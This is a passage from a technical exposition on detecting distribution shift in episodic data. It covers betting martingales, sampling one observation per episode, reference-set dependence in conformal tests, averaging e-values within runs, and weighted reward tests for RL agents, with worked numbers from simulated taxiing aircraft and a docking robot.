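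### Why rescaling does not repair a bet

Even an exact divisor corrects only the variance of a mean. That is enough for a single z-test on many episodes, where the mean is close to normal. It does not account for repeated looks at the data, and other statistics need more than a variance correction.

Suppose a classifier misreads 5% of images on average, and misreadings within a run have a correlation of 0.5. Ten runs of 30 images count as 19.4 independent images, so the chance of seeing no misreading would be 0.95¹⁹·⁴, or 37%. If each run has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with the same mean and correlation, the chance is 13%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore treats substituting the effective sample size as a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta model. Rank statistics have a similar difficulty. *Unified and Simple Sample Size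 Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) finds that for a standard rank test, the design effect does not reduce to a simple multiplier for the sample size.

Betting tests are harder to repair, because Ville's inequality puts a condition on each bet and not on the variance of a total. Take guesses that have a 90% chance of the same outcome as the one before. Their correlation is 0.8 and the long-series divisor is 9, so a bettor might cut the stakes to a ninth. A right guess then multiplies wealth by 1.051 instead of 1.462, and a wrong one by 0.949. After a right guess, the next factor still averages

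0.9 × 1.051 + 0.1 × 0.949 = 1.041.

The bet remains favourable at any stake above zero. A bettor who always backs a repeat of the last outcome gains about 4% in wealth per guess and typically reaches 100 after about 116 guesses, or four taxi runs, even though the distribution hasn't shifted. Smaller stakes delay this false alarm but don't prevent it.

When observations within an episode are correlated, fair bets are easiest to arrange between episodes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) updates the evidence only when a cluster of observations is complete, much as Luo and colleagues' monitor bets once per run.

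## Does taking one observation per episode restore the guarantee?

Taking one observation per episode restores the guarantee if whole episodes are exchangeable and the operator picks the observation by the same rule in every episode. For example, the operator could draw one image at random from each taxi run. The resulting stream is exchangeable no matter how closely the images within a run resemble one another.

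Research on prediction also takes one observation per group. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, predict a measurement on a new subject from repeated measurements on earlier ones. They get independent data by choosing one measurement at random from each subject, which they call "subsampling once". Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use the example of schoolchildren. If classmates resemble one another, pupils from several classrooms are not exchangeable unless each classroom supplies just one. Both papers assume that order within a group doesn't matter, which is reasonable for classmates but false for the images of a taxi run. The proof for monitoring doesn't need that assumption.

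### Why the sampled observations are exchangeable

Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the episodes, each a complete run with its images in their original order.

1. For each episode, draw a random number Uᵢ between 0 and 1, independently of everything else.
2. The pairs (Eᵢ, Uᵢ) are exchangeable. Reordering the episodes does not change their joint distribution, by assumption, and reordering independent random numbers from one distribution doesn't either.
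3. Let the sampled observation be Xᵢ = g(Eᵢ, Uᵢ), with the same function g for every episode. For a uniform draw, g cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into as many equal parts as the run has images, and returns the image whose part contains Uᵢ.
4. Reordering the observations gives the same result as reordering the pairs and then applying g to each. Since reordering the pairs leaves their joint distribution unchanged, reordering the observations does too.

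Step 4 is a special case of Dean and Verducci's theorem that a transformation preserves exchangeability if every reordering of its output can also be produced by reordering its input. Kuchibhotla (2020) presents the theorem in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*.

The proof makes no assumption about what happens inside an episode. The light can be constant or flickering, and episodes can differ in length, because the length is part of Eᵢ. The rule for choosing an image from each episode need not be random either. Taking the first image or the darkest one would work.

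The guarantee fails if old and new runs are sampled by different rules. Suppose the archive kept only the first image of each past run, while the monitor draws from the whole of each new run. Many of the new images then show a stretch of runway that no reference image shows. A network can learn to recognise it, and wealth then grows although nothing has shifted. The false-alarm probability can also rise from 1% to as much as 10% if an operator repeats the test with ten sets of random draws and acts on the largest wealth.

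The operator also has to choose what counts as an episode. Luo and colleagues suggest that when many robots work at once, each robot can count as a separate episode. That is risky if the robots share their conditions. Images from ten aircraft taxiing through the same fog resemble one another much as 30 images from one run do, so one foggy hour could make all ten bets win. In that case the hour is the better episode, and the monitor should draw one image from it.

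### The recency-prediction monitor

Luo and colleagues chose to work by episode because of the correlation within episodes. They list the restriction to episodic settings as a limitation of their method, and in their conclusion they say they would like to extend shift detection to correlated data. Their monitor needs some preparation before deployment:

1. Draw one image at random from each past run.
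2. Split these images into a randomly chosen held-back set, a set of older images and a set of more recent ones.
3. Train a neural network on shuffled pairs, each with one older and one more recent image, to pick the more recent.

It then repeats the following steps after every new run:

1. Draw one image at random from the run and pair it with a randomly chosen image from the held-back set.
2. Shuffle the pair and let the network guess which image is newer.
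3. Multiply wealth by 1.462 if the guess is right and by 0.538 if it is wrong.
4. Raise an alarm if wealth has reached 100.
5. Otherwise, add the new image to the more recent set and fine-tune the network.

The order of the images provides the labels, so nobody has to label them by hand. Each update of the network took less than two seconds on a laptop. The guarantee holds exactly only if the monitor uses each reference image no more than once, because reuse creates dependence between rounds. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) makes this point for ranks.

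Without a shift, the guess is right half the time for any network, because the network picks the same image regardless of which of the two is newer. If runs are exchangeable, swapping the new run with the reference run and leaving the others in place does not change the joint distribution. The earlier images and guesses therefore give no information about which of the two images is newer, and the probability of a correct guess is still one half given all of them.

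Luo and colleagues prove a weaker statement, that each guess taken alone has even odds. Ville's inequality requires the stronger one.

Fine-tuning the network on each new image doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the network guesses first. If it trained on the image first, a network that memorised its training images would always guess correctly, and the alarm would sound after 13 runs whether or not there was a shift. *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* describes a related method that scores the classifier on each new observation before updating it, and proves that this order preserves the bound on false positives.

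### How many episodes an alarm takes

Let a be the network's accuracy after a shift. A right guess adds 0.380 to the logarithm of wealth and a wrong one subtracts 0.620, so the average change per episode is

0.380a − 0.620(1 − a) = a − 0.620.

An alarm requires wealth to grow from 1 to 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so this takes about 4.605/(a − 0.620) episodes, where a is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that is 4.605/0.180, or about 26 episodes.

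Other stakes would do better at most accuracies. A bettor who knew the accuracy in advance would put a share a of the money on "right" and the rest on "wrong", so that wealth is multiplied by 2a or by 2(1 − a). The logarithm of wealth then grows on average by

ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

per episode, which is positive for any accuracy other than one half.

| Accuracy after the shift | Episodes to alarm, fixed stakes | Episodes to alarm, ideal stakes |
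|---|---|---|
| 60% | no steady growth | 229 |
| 65% | 154 | 101 |
| 70% | 58 | 56 |
| 80% | 26 | 24 |
| 90% | 16 | 13 |
| 100% | 13 | 7 |

The fixed stakes are close to optimal when accuracy is between 70% and 80%, but they miss weak shifts that other stakes would catch. Nobody knows the accuracy in advance, so Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, adjust the stake after every guess based on the results so far. In their game, the classifier sees one observation at a time and guesses which of two sources it came from. They prove that for a classifier with accuracy a above one half, the logarithm of wealth grows in the long run by at least (a − 0.5)² per guess. At 60% accuracy this is 0.01, enough for wealth to reach 100 in about 460 guesses.

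All these figures assume that the shift happens when monitoring begins. Before a shift, accuracy is 50% and the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.120 per episode. At 80% accuracy after the shift, it rises by 0.180 per episode, so each episode before the shift adds 0.120/0.180, or two thirds of an episode, to the delay between the shift and the alarm. If the shift comes after 100 episodes, that delay is about 92 episodes instead of 26.

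### Experiments on a runway and a docking robot

Luo and colleagues created 1,000 taxi runs in a flight simulator, with varying weather and starting positions. The 639 morning and afternoon runs served as past data, and the monitor received the 361 evening runs in chronological order. They compared the monitor with two conformal test martingales that scored each image by its distance from the nearest earlier image. One measured distance between the images themselves, and the other between features that a pre-trained neural network extracted from them. They ran 100 trials of this experiment and 300 trials of a separate one without a shift, which used only morning runs.

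| | Recency monitor | Conformal, raw images | Conformal, extracted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night: mean episodes to alarm | 14.45 | 161.18 | 37.44 |
| Day to night: shifts missed | 0% | 34% | 1% |
| No shift: false alarms in 300 trials | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In a related simulation, an aircraft steering by camera consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 pm. The recency monitor raised its alarm at 5:12 pm on average, the feature-based martingale at 5:30 pm and the raw-image martingale at 7:25 pm.

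The comparison is between ways of betting, and a trained classifier clearly beat a distance score here. It does not measure the gain from sampling by episode, because the two conformal methods also received one random image per run. No experiment in the paper applies a monitor to all 30 images from each run. Support for episode sampling therefore comes from the proof and from experiments elsewhere, such as those of Prati and de Faria, whose detector raised false alarms in most runs when the records kept their natural order.

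We can also estimate the network's accuracy from the mean of 14.45 episodes. With these stakes, the alarm can come after 13 episodes if every guess is right, after 15 with one wrong guess, after 18 with two and after 21 with three. The mean therefore implies fewer than one wrong guess per trial on average, or about 95% accuracy. This is surprisingly good, since the authors say images from just after 5 pm look very similar to earlier ones. The training pairs probably helped, because the network had learned to tell earlier images from later ones on days when the light was already changing, and the light kept changing in the same way into the evening.

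A second simulation had no such trend. The 200 past runs took place at random times between 8 am and 10 pm with the camera in its normal position, and the 200 new runs at random times with the camera slightly askew. The mean time to alarm rose to 21.8 episodes. The monitor detected the shift in all 100 trials and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials.

In both simulations the shift was present from the first monitored run, so wealth had no time to shrink before the shift began. If the aircraft had first taxied normally for months, the test would have taken much longer to detect the shift.

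The two false alarms came after 44 and 57 runs, when the network had made 32 and 40 right guesses by chance. A 1% false-alarm probability allows three false alarms in 300 trials on average, so the result fits the guarantee. But 300 trials are too few to confirm it, because two false alarms are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.4%. The trials also depart slightly from the conditions of the proof. Each trial had 200 new runs but held back only some of its 200 past runs, so a trial without an alarm must have reused some reference images.

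Luo and colleagues also tested a physical robot that floats almost without friction over a granite table. It uses jets of cold gas to move and a camera to steer towards a docking target. They used 30 normal episodes for training, then stuck one more white strip over the target after each episode to imitate paint that chips off with every docking. The recency monitor raised an alarm at episode 21, which with these stakes means 18 right guesses and 3 wrong ones. The robot first failed to reach the target at episode 30, and neither conformal method had raised an alarm by then. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one robot and one sequence of damage.

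On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the recency monitor had the shortest mean delay for 9 of 15 kinds of image corruption. But for JPEG compression it needed 315.8 images on average, compared with 36.1 for the feature-based martingale. The network has to learn each new kind of shift from a few examples, and compression leaves few visible traces in an image 32 pixels wide.

More recent methods choose their bets more flexibly but still require sampling by episode. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates its hypothesis about what has changed after every observation. In some versions, a language model proposes candidate explanations. The paper's data include output from an AI system that writes clinical notes. The method assumes independent observations, so a hospital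 with several notes per patient would still have to draw one note from each patient.

### What the sampling gives up

The monitor receives only one of the 30 images in each run. This loses little information when the images are nearly alike, and more as the correlation between them falls. If every pair of images in a run has a correlation of 0.5, the run is equivalent to 1.94 independent images for estimating a mean, so a single image keeps about half of the information. At a correlation of 0.1, the run is equivalent to 7.7 independent images, and a single image keeps 13%.

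Sampling one image per run delays detection most when faults are brief. Suppose that after a shift, one image in every run shows an obvious glitch. The monitor draws that image in 1 run out of 30 and guesses at random in the others, so its accuracy is only 51.7%. The fixed stakes never produce steady growth at that accuracy, and even the ideal stake needs about 8,300 runs to detect the shift. Staking more when the network is confident, as one version of the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas does, can detect it much sooner. If wealth grows by half each time the monitor draws the glitch and stays the same otherwise, the test needs 12 such draws, or about 360 runs. Averaging bets over several images from the same run can recover more of the lost data.

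The random draw also makes the alarm date partly arbitrary. Two operators with identical runs can draw different images and get alarms weeks apart. Dunn and colleagues similarly criticize subsampling only once because it ignores most of the data and may not be reproducible.

With the stakes Luo and colleagues use, the test also cannot raise an alarm before the 13th episode, however drastic the shift. Staking everything on "right" would still take at least seven episodes, and one wrong guess would wipe out all the bettor's wealth. Luo and colleagues accept this delay and say the monitor should inform decisions about later deployments, not trigger an intervention during an episode.

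The time it takes to collect 13 episodes depends on how often runs start. The simulated evening had 361 runs in five hours, or one every 50 seconds, so the alarm could come at 5:12 pm. With one run every ten minutes from 5 pm, the 13th would not start until 7 pm, 40 minutes after the failures began. Luo and colleagues therefore say the method is mostly useful when conditions change slowly relative to the number of robots deployed.

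The most serious gap concerns shifts that alter only the order of events within an episode. In the stream of dark and bright images, for example, neighbours match 90% of the time. If a fault lowers this to 50%, half the images are still bright, so a single random image has the same distribution as before. The guess then stays at even odds, whatever the network and however many runs it sees.

Real faults can look ordinary in a single frame or measurement. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) give three examples in *CODiT*: a camera that gets stuck and repeats one image, a car skidding on a slippery road, and the walking patterns of patients with Parkinson's disease. Two detectors that judge frames one at a time both performed poorly in their tests on the stuck camera.

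Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar problem in agents that learn by trial and error. They replaced independent noise in the agent's observations with noise that carries over from one step to the next, as a smudge on a lens would. The leading detectors of the time failed to identify this noise, but a detector that computes features from a whole stretch of observations succeeded. Delayed observations are another example, which *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes among its nine kinds of anomaly. It cautions that detection results for delays need checking against false-positive rates.

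Sampling by episode can catch some of these faults if the monitor draws a short clip instead of a single image. The proof still applies because g can return three consecutive images, and the monitor still makes one bet per run. A stuck camera then shows up as three identical images. A delay between the aircraft's controls and its camera shows up only if the clip also records the control commands, and the monitor can still miss a change that unfolds over a longer period than the clip.

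## What can new episodes safely be compared with?

Drawing one observation per episode keeps the new observations independent of one another, but reusing reference data can make the comparisons dependent. If a monitor compares every new episode with the same old episodes, a peculiarity of those old episodes affects every comparison.

### One reference run, used forever

Suppose a fixed classifier gives every image a score and, when comparing two images, picks the one with the higher score as the newer. The monitor compares every new run with the same reference run. All runs are independent, and the distribution does not shift.

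If the reference image scores lower than 80% of images, the classifier is right 80% of the time. With the stakes of the example game, wealth grows without limit whenever accuracy is above 62%, so a false alarm is certain if the reference image is in the lowest 38% of scores. The probability of this is 0.38, because the reference image's score is equally likely to fall at any percentile. For a reference image at the 20th percentile, the false alarm typically takes about 26 runs.

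Each guess is still right half the time, averaged over all possible reference runs. But a right guess is evidence that the reference image has a low score, which makes the next guess more likely to be right. After one right guess, the second has a 2/3 chance of being right, and after k right guesses in a row, the next has a chance of (k + 1)/(k + 2). The probability that the first 13 guesses are all right is therefore 1/14, or about 7%, compared with 1 in 8,192 for independent guesses.

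A *Pólya urn* produces the same pattern. The urn starts with one ball marked "right" and one marked "wrong", and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same kind. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023) prove in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* that conformal p-values sharing one reference set jointly follow a Pólya urn model.

### The gap in the recency-prediction proof

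These guesses, like the 30 identical guesses from one taxi run, are a counterexample to Luo and colleagues' lemma that wealth is a martingale. After one right guess, the next is right with probability 2/3, so it multiplies wealth by an average of 2/3 × 1.462 + 1/3 × 0.538 = 1.154 instead of 1. This happens because the first guess is evidence about the classifier's accuracy, which the proof doesn't take into account.

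Discarding each reference run after one use restores the guarantee, but then 213 reference runs last for only 213 new ones. Monitored runs cannot simply replace the discarded ones. If the classifier has just rated a monitored image as newer than its partner, that image probably has a high score. Even without a shift, the next new image then has only a 1/3 chance of scoring higher, so a bettor who noticed this could profit.

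The gap probably did little harm to the published monitor. In the day-to-night simulation, Luo and colleagues held back 213 reference images. If the monitor draws from them with replacement and the classifier is fixed, the classifier's accuracy without a shift depends on the average percentile of the 213 images. That accuracy has a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points around 50%, so 62% is six standard deviations away. By a rough calculation, the bound on the false-alarm probability is 1.3% instead of 1%.

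The trials without a shift started from only 200 past runs. If a third of those were held back, as in the main simulation, the same calculation gives about 2.5%. The two false alarms in 300 trials show no sign of such an increase.

Two design choices limit the damage. The network never trains on the held-back images, so it can't memorise them as old. The stakes are also fixed, whereas an adaptive bettor can profit from any accuracy other than 50%. With 213 reference images, an error of two percentage points is typical, and at 52% accuracy an adaptive bettor's wealth would reach 100 after about 5,900 runs.

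### Ranking against a fixed set

A conformal test martingale normally avoids this problem by adding every new observation to the pool it ranks against, which keeps the p-values independent and uniform when the distribution doesn't shift. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that an operator can therefore simulate how wealth behaves without a shift by feeding the bettor random numbers.

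If the reference pool stays fixed, the p-values are dependent. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that any two p-values computed by ranking new observations against the same n references have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2). With 500 references this is only 0.002, but it affects every pair of new observations. Compared with independent p-values, the variance of the sum of m p-values is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2), the design effect, which is about 4 when m is three times n.

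Bates and colleagues worked out the consequences for Fisher's combination test, a one-off test that sums the logarithms of the p-values. In large samples with three new observations per reference observation, a nominal 5% test rejects 20.5% of the time when nothing has changed. As that ratio grows, the rate approaches 50%. These rates are averages over all possible reference sets, but each operator has only one set. By their formula, about one operator in six has a reference set that makes the test reject at least 53% of the time when nothing has changed.

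*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) finds that the randomness of a fixed reference set persists however many new points the test ranks. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) shows that the p-values remain dependent even when the random fraction θ is drawn separately for each one, because they all use the same references.

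The longer a sequential betting test runs, the more chances the error has to cause a false alarm. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) simulates a betting test that ranks new observations against a fixed reference set and treats the p-values as independent. The test's false-alarm rate exceeded the nominal 5% even with large reference sets, and the excess was largest with small ones.

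We can estimate how long such a false alarm takes. With n references, the average p-value without a shift typically differs from one half by about 1/√(12n), or 0.013 for 500 references. A bettor who has learned the direction of this error can increase the logarithm of wealth by about 1/(2n) per observation. Wealth then reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% test, after about 6n observations, or 3,000 in this case.

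### How a growing pool dilutes the evidence

A growing pool keeps the p-values independent but makes a lasting shift harder to detect. After the shift, the new observations join the pool, so later ones look increasingly normal. Shaer and colleagues call this test-time contamination.

They demonstrated it with 100 references and 300 further observations from a normal distribution, followed by 2,000 observations whose mean was one standard deviation higher. At first, a shifted observation exceeds 76% of the pool on average. This falls to 63% once 400 shifted observations have joined the 400 ordinary ones, and to 54% by the end. Without a shift, it would be 50%. A bettor who hasn't reached the threshold early on therefore finds it increasingly hard to do so.

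### A confidence band built into the bet

Shaer and colleagues keep the reference set fixed and allow for its error in the bet. Let p be the share of references that score no higher than the new observation. If the true distribution of scores were known, p could be an exact percentile, with an average of one half when nothing has shifted. With n independent references, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such share is within

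ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true percentile. The bettor chooses a stake η between −1 and 1 before seeing p, positive for a bet on high scores and negative for a bet on low ones. Apart from a small smoothing term, wealth is then multiplied by

1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε), where κ = 1/(½ + ε).

The term |η|ε reduces the payoff of every bet, whatever the outcome. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) compare it to a tax in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. With 500 references and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.061 and κ is 1.78. A stake of 0.5 then multiplies wealth by 1.21 if the new observation outscores 80% of the references, by 0.99 if it outscores 55%, and by 0.95 if it outscores 50%.

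If the band holds and there is no shift, the average of p is within ε of one half, so the charge is at least as large as any gain the bettor could expect from errors in the reference set. Once the reference set is fixed, the new observations are independent of one another, so this remains true whatever the earlier observations were, and Ville's inequality applies.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the operator has a reference set for which the false-alarm probability is at most α. Liu and colleagues derive an overall bound of α + (1 − α)δ, which is about 6% when α = 1% and δ = 5%. Most of that comes from δ, the band's share of the risk. An operator who wants 1% overall could set α and δ to 0.5% each. This would raise the wealth threshold to 200 and, with 500 references, increase ε from 0.061 to 0.077.

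The correction also makes small shifts hard to detect, because wealth grows steadily only if a shift moves the average of p more than ε away from one half. The last column below expresses this threshold as the mean of a normally distributed score, ignoring the error in the particular reference set.

| Independent references | Half-width ε at 95% | Shift in the mean needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
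| 30 | 0.248 | 0.95 standard deviations |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.49 |
| 213 | 0.093 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.11 |

For larger shifts, Shaer and colleagues prove that the test is certain to raise an alarm eventually. Their bound on the expected delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin above ε, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the bound. The test doesn't detect a shift that makes scores more variable without changing the average of p, because the bet responds only to that average.

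The references in the table are episodes, not images. An operator with 3,000 images from 100 taxi runs might calculate ε as 0.025. But if the light is constant within each run and determines the score, those images provide only 100 independent scores, and the correct value is 0.136. The narrower band would bring back the false alarms it is supposed to prevent. The operator should therefore sample the reference data by episode too. The band also requires the runs to be independent of each other, so 500 runs from ten days of very different weather may be equivalent to far fewer independent runs.

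### Detection delays and the version without tuning

Shaer and colleagues compared their fixed-reference test with the growing-pool version on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur and noise. The score was the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which measures how unsure the classifier is. The fixed-reference test detected the corruptions faster when it had at least 500 references, but with only 100, its band was too wide. For the group of subtle corruptions that includes JPEG compression, the fixed-reference test missed 9 of 150 shifts in a stream of 37,500 images, and the growing-pool test missed 4.

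Their test has several settings, including a limit on the stakes, a threshold below which it places no bet, and a warm-up period. The best values depend on how long the stream stays normal, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues removed these settings, so the operator chooses only α and δ. Their method treats each bet as a split of wealth between cash, a bet on high scores and a bet on low scores, and it divides the starting wealth among bettors who begin at different times.

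In their simulations with 1,000 references, the mean score rose by one standard deviation after a quiet period of varying length. The table gives the median delay, measured in observations, at α = 5%.

| Quiet observations before the shift | Growing pool | Fixed references, Shaer and colleagues | Fixed references, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 24 | 22 |
| 600 | 84 | 73 | 48 |
| 4,000 | 227 | 216 | 54 |

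After 4,000 observations without a shift, holding the reference set fixed shortens the detection delay by only 11 observations, because the pool then contains so many ordinary scores that adding 200 shifted ones hardly changes it. The longer delay comes mainly from the rule that sets the stakes. Liu and colleagues found that wealth had barely shrunk by the time of the shift, but the older rule needed many observations to move its stake away from zero.

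False alarms were rare with both fixed-reference tests. Liu and colleagues ran 100 streams without a shift for each of 11 reference sizes, from 10 to 5,000. Their own test raised 2 false alarms in the 1,100 streams, and the earlier one raised 3. With δ at 10%, the bound on the false alarm rate was 14.5%, far above either test's observed rate, so the band is very cautious. The observations were all independent draws, so each corresponds to one episode.

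On ImageNet-C with 1,000 references and 8,000 normal images before the corruption, the median delay was about 51 images for the method of Liu and colleagues, 245 for that of Shaer and colleagues and 264 for the growing pool. But with only 100 references and 125 to 1,000 normal images before the corruption, the growing pool was the fastest, because the normal images added to it made its ranks more precise. An operator who starts with few reference episodes may therefore do better by letting the pool grow.

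## Can a valid test use every observation in an episode?

A test can use every observation in an episode if it treats the episode as one data point and updates its wealth only once per episode. Correlation within an episode doesn't invalidate the test, because each bet only has to be fair given the earlier episodes. The operator still has to decide how to combine 30 correlated images, or 1,000 correlated rewards, into a single bet.

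### Averaging the bets within a run

The simplest way to use every image in the guessing game is to average the factors from a run. The monitor pairs each image in the new run with the image at the same position in a fresh reference run. The classifier guesses which image in each of the 30 pairs is newer. With the stakes that Luo and colleagues use, each guess yields a factor of 1.462 or 0.538. At the end of the run, the monitor multiplies its wealth by the average of the 30 factors.

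Suppose 24 of the 30 guesses are right. The average factor is

(24 × 1.462 + 6 × 0.538)/30 = 1.277.

Multiplying all 30 factors together would give about 221 instead, and the alarm would sound after a single run.

Averaging keeps the guarantee for two reasons:

1. If runs are exchangeable, each guess is right with probability one half given everything in the earlier runs, by the same swapping argument as for one image per run. Each factor therefore has an expected value of 1.
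2. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however strongly the factors are correlated. The run's single factor therefore also has an expected value of 1.

Wealth is then a test martingale updated once per run, so Ville's inequality applies. The second step of the argument fails for a product, because its expected value depends on the correlation between its factors.

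The classifier must stay fixed until the run ends, because if it learned the run's lighting partway through, its later guesses would be unfair. When runs differ in length, the monitor can average over every pair of one new image and one reference image, and the swapping argument still holds.

The plain average is also hard to improve on. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, consider rules that treat all their inputs alike and stay valid under every kind of dependence. They prove that whenever such a rule gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large. Suppose a rule turned a list of e-values with average a > 1 into a larger result b. Now suppose the inputs are that list in random order with probability 1/a, and all zeros otherwise. Each input has an expected value of a × 1/a = 1, so it is a valid e-value. But the rule's result has an expected value of at least b/a, which is more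 than 1, so the rule is not valid.

The weights can also be unequal, as long as the operator fixes them before the run and they add up to 1. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) proves this for weights w and 1 − w by showing that the expected value is at most w + (1 − w) = 1. An operator who worries most about the far end of the runway could therefore give those images more weight.

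The monitor still multiplies e-values across runs. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* recommends the same approach in general, averaging e-values whose dependence is unknown and betting sequentially with those that arrive one after another. Koning (2023), in *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values*, studies the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. One player's shots contain little evidence either way, so Koning computes one e-value per player and multiplies them.

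### What averaging gains

Averaging gives at least as much expected logarithmic growth as drawing one of the pairs at random. The expected change in the logarithm of wealth is the average of the 30 logarithms with a random draw and the logarithm of the average with averaging. The second is at least as large by Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm curves downwards. In a run with 24 right guesses, the change is 0.245 with averaging and 0.180 with a random draw. If every run after a shift went like this, wealth would reach 100 after 19 runs with averaging and about 26 with a random draw. The two methods are equal when all the factors in a run are the same, as when constant light decides every guess.

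Averaging also makes larger bets safe. A bettor who stakes everything on "right" in every pair multiplies their wealth after each run by twice the share of right guesses. In this example that factor is 1.6, so their wealth reaches 100 after 10 runs. With one image per run, the same bettor would lose everything at the first wrong guess.

The gain can be small when a fault affects few images. In the earlier example, one image per run shows an obvious glitch, and a bettor gains 50% on that image and nothing on the others. The average factor is (1.5 + 29)/30 = 1.017, so an alarm takes about 280 runs, compared with about 360 when the monitor draws one image at random.

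If the glitch always appears at the same point in the run, the bettor can do much better by averaging wealth instead of factors. The bettor splits the starting money into 30 accounts, one for each position in the run, and never moves money between them. Each account is a fair game from run to run, so their total is too. If the glitch is always in image 12, that account grows by half in every run, and the total passes 100 after 20 runs. If the glitch moves around, averaging the factors is better.

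Neither method can detect a fault that is visible only when the images are considered together, such as a change in their order. To detect such a fault, the classifier could look at two complete runs and make a single guess about which is newer. This guess is fair for the same reason as before, but the classifier has to learn from only a few hundred very large inputs. When the observations are single numbers, statistical theory can directly specify how to combine them.

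### Weighting the steps of an episode

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) describes how to monitor trained software agents through their rewards, the scores an agent receives at each step of a task. The paper defines a *T-long episodic signal* as a stream in which every episode of T steps is an independent draw from one joint distribution. Steps within an episode can have different means and variances and any pattern of correlation. The latest episode may be incomplete. Independence between episodes is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

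The operator uses the reference episodes to estimate the mean reward at each step, a list μ of T numbers, and the T-by-T covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of the reward at each step and the covariances between steps. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the correlations last for hundreds of steps. They depend on where the steps are in the episode as well as the distance between them, so a single autocorrelation function could not describe them.

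Suppose that the rewards are normally distributed and that a fault lowers the mean reward by the same amount ε at every step. Let x be the observed rewards and **1** a column of ones. Twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "no fault" and "fault" is

2ε **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ε² **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**.

The likelihood ratio depends on the observed rewards only through **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹x, a weighted sum with weights **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the best chance of detecting the fault at a given false-positive rate, so the best test rejects when this sum is too low. The weights do not depend on ε, so the operator need not know the size of the fault. If the steps are uncorrelated, each weight is 1 divided by that step's variance, so noisier steps count for less.

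Without the assumption of normality, this test may not be the best one, but Greenberg and Mannor prove that with many episodes it detects a small uniform fall at least as well as the plain mean reward does. The squared gain is

G² = (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ**1**)/T².

For small falls, the plain mean needs about G² times as many episodes as the weighted sum to have the same chance of detection.

Take an episode of two uncorrelated steps with variances 1 and 100. The weights are 1 and 0.01, and

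G² = (1 + 0.01)(1 + 100)/4 = 25.5.

Most of this gain comes from giving the noisy step very little weight. The plain mean of the two steps has a variance of 25.25, so an operator would do far better using the first step alone. Greenberg and Mannor found the same effect in HalfCheetah, where in some scenarios the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps.

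There is no gain if all steps have the same variance and all pairs of steps have the same correlation. The weights are then equal, so the weighted sum is a multiple of the plain mean and G² is 1. Greenberg and Mannor state a formula that incorrectly implies a gain in this example, because it implies one whenever the eigenvalues of Σ differ. Their proof assumes that no eigenvector has entries that sum to zero, but in this example all except one have entries that do. G² exceeds 1 exactly when the rows of Σ have different sums, meaning that some steps have a larger total covariance with the episode than others.

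Correlation alone may therefore produce little gain. In a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and 30 steps, the rows differ only near the ends of the episode, and G² is 1.12. Unequal variances are more likely to produce large gains.

Many faults affect only part of an episode. For these, Greenberg and Mannor assume that the mean falls at an unknown share p of the steps. Searching every possible subset of steps would take too long, so they use an approximation:

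1. Compute Σ⁻¹(x − μ), which gives one number per step.
2. Add up these numbers across episodes, separately for each position in the episode.
3. Sum the lowest pT of the totals and discard the rest.

When rewards are normally distributed and fall only slightly, this *partial-degradation test* is nearly as powerful as the best possible test. With p = 0.9 and 40 positions per episode, it leaves out the four highest totals, so a few positions that happen to improve cannot mask a decline at the others.

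### A threshold from resampled episodes

The weighted sum still needs a threshold that allows for repeated testing. Greenberg and Mannor find one by a *bootstrap*, which means resampling the reference data to imitate new data. Their version, called BFAR, resamples whole episodes:

1. Draw reference episodes at random, with replacement, and join them into a stream as long as the planned monitoring period plus the longest lookback window.
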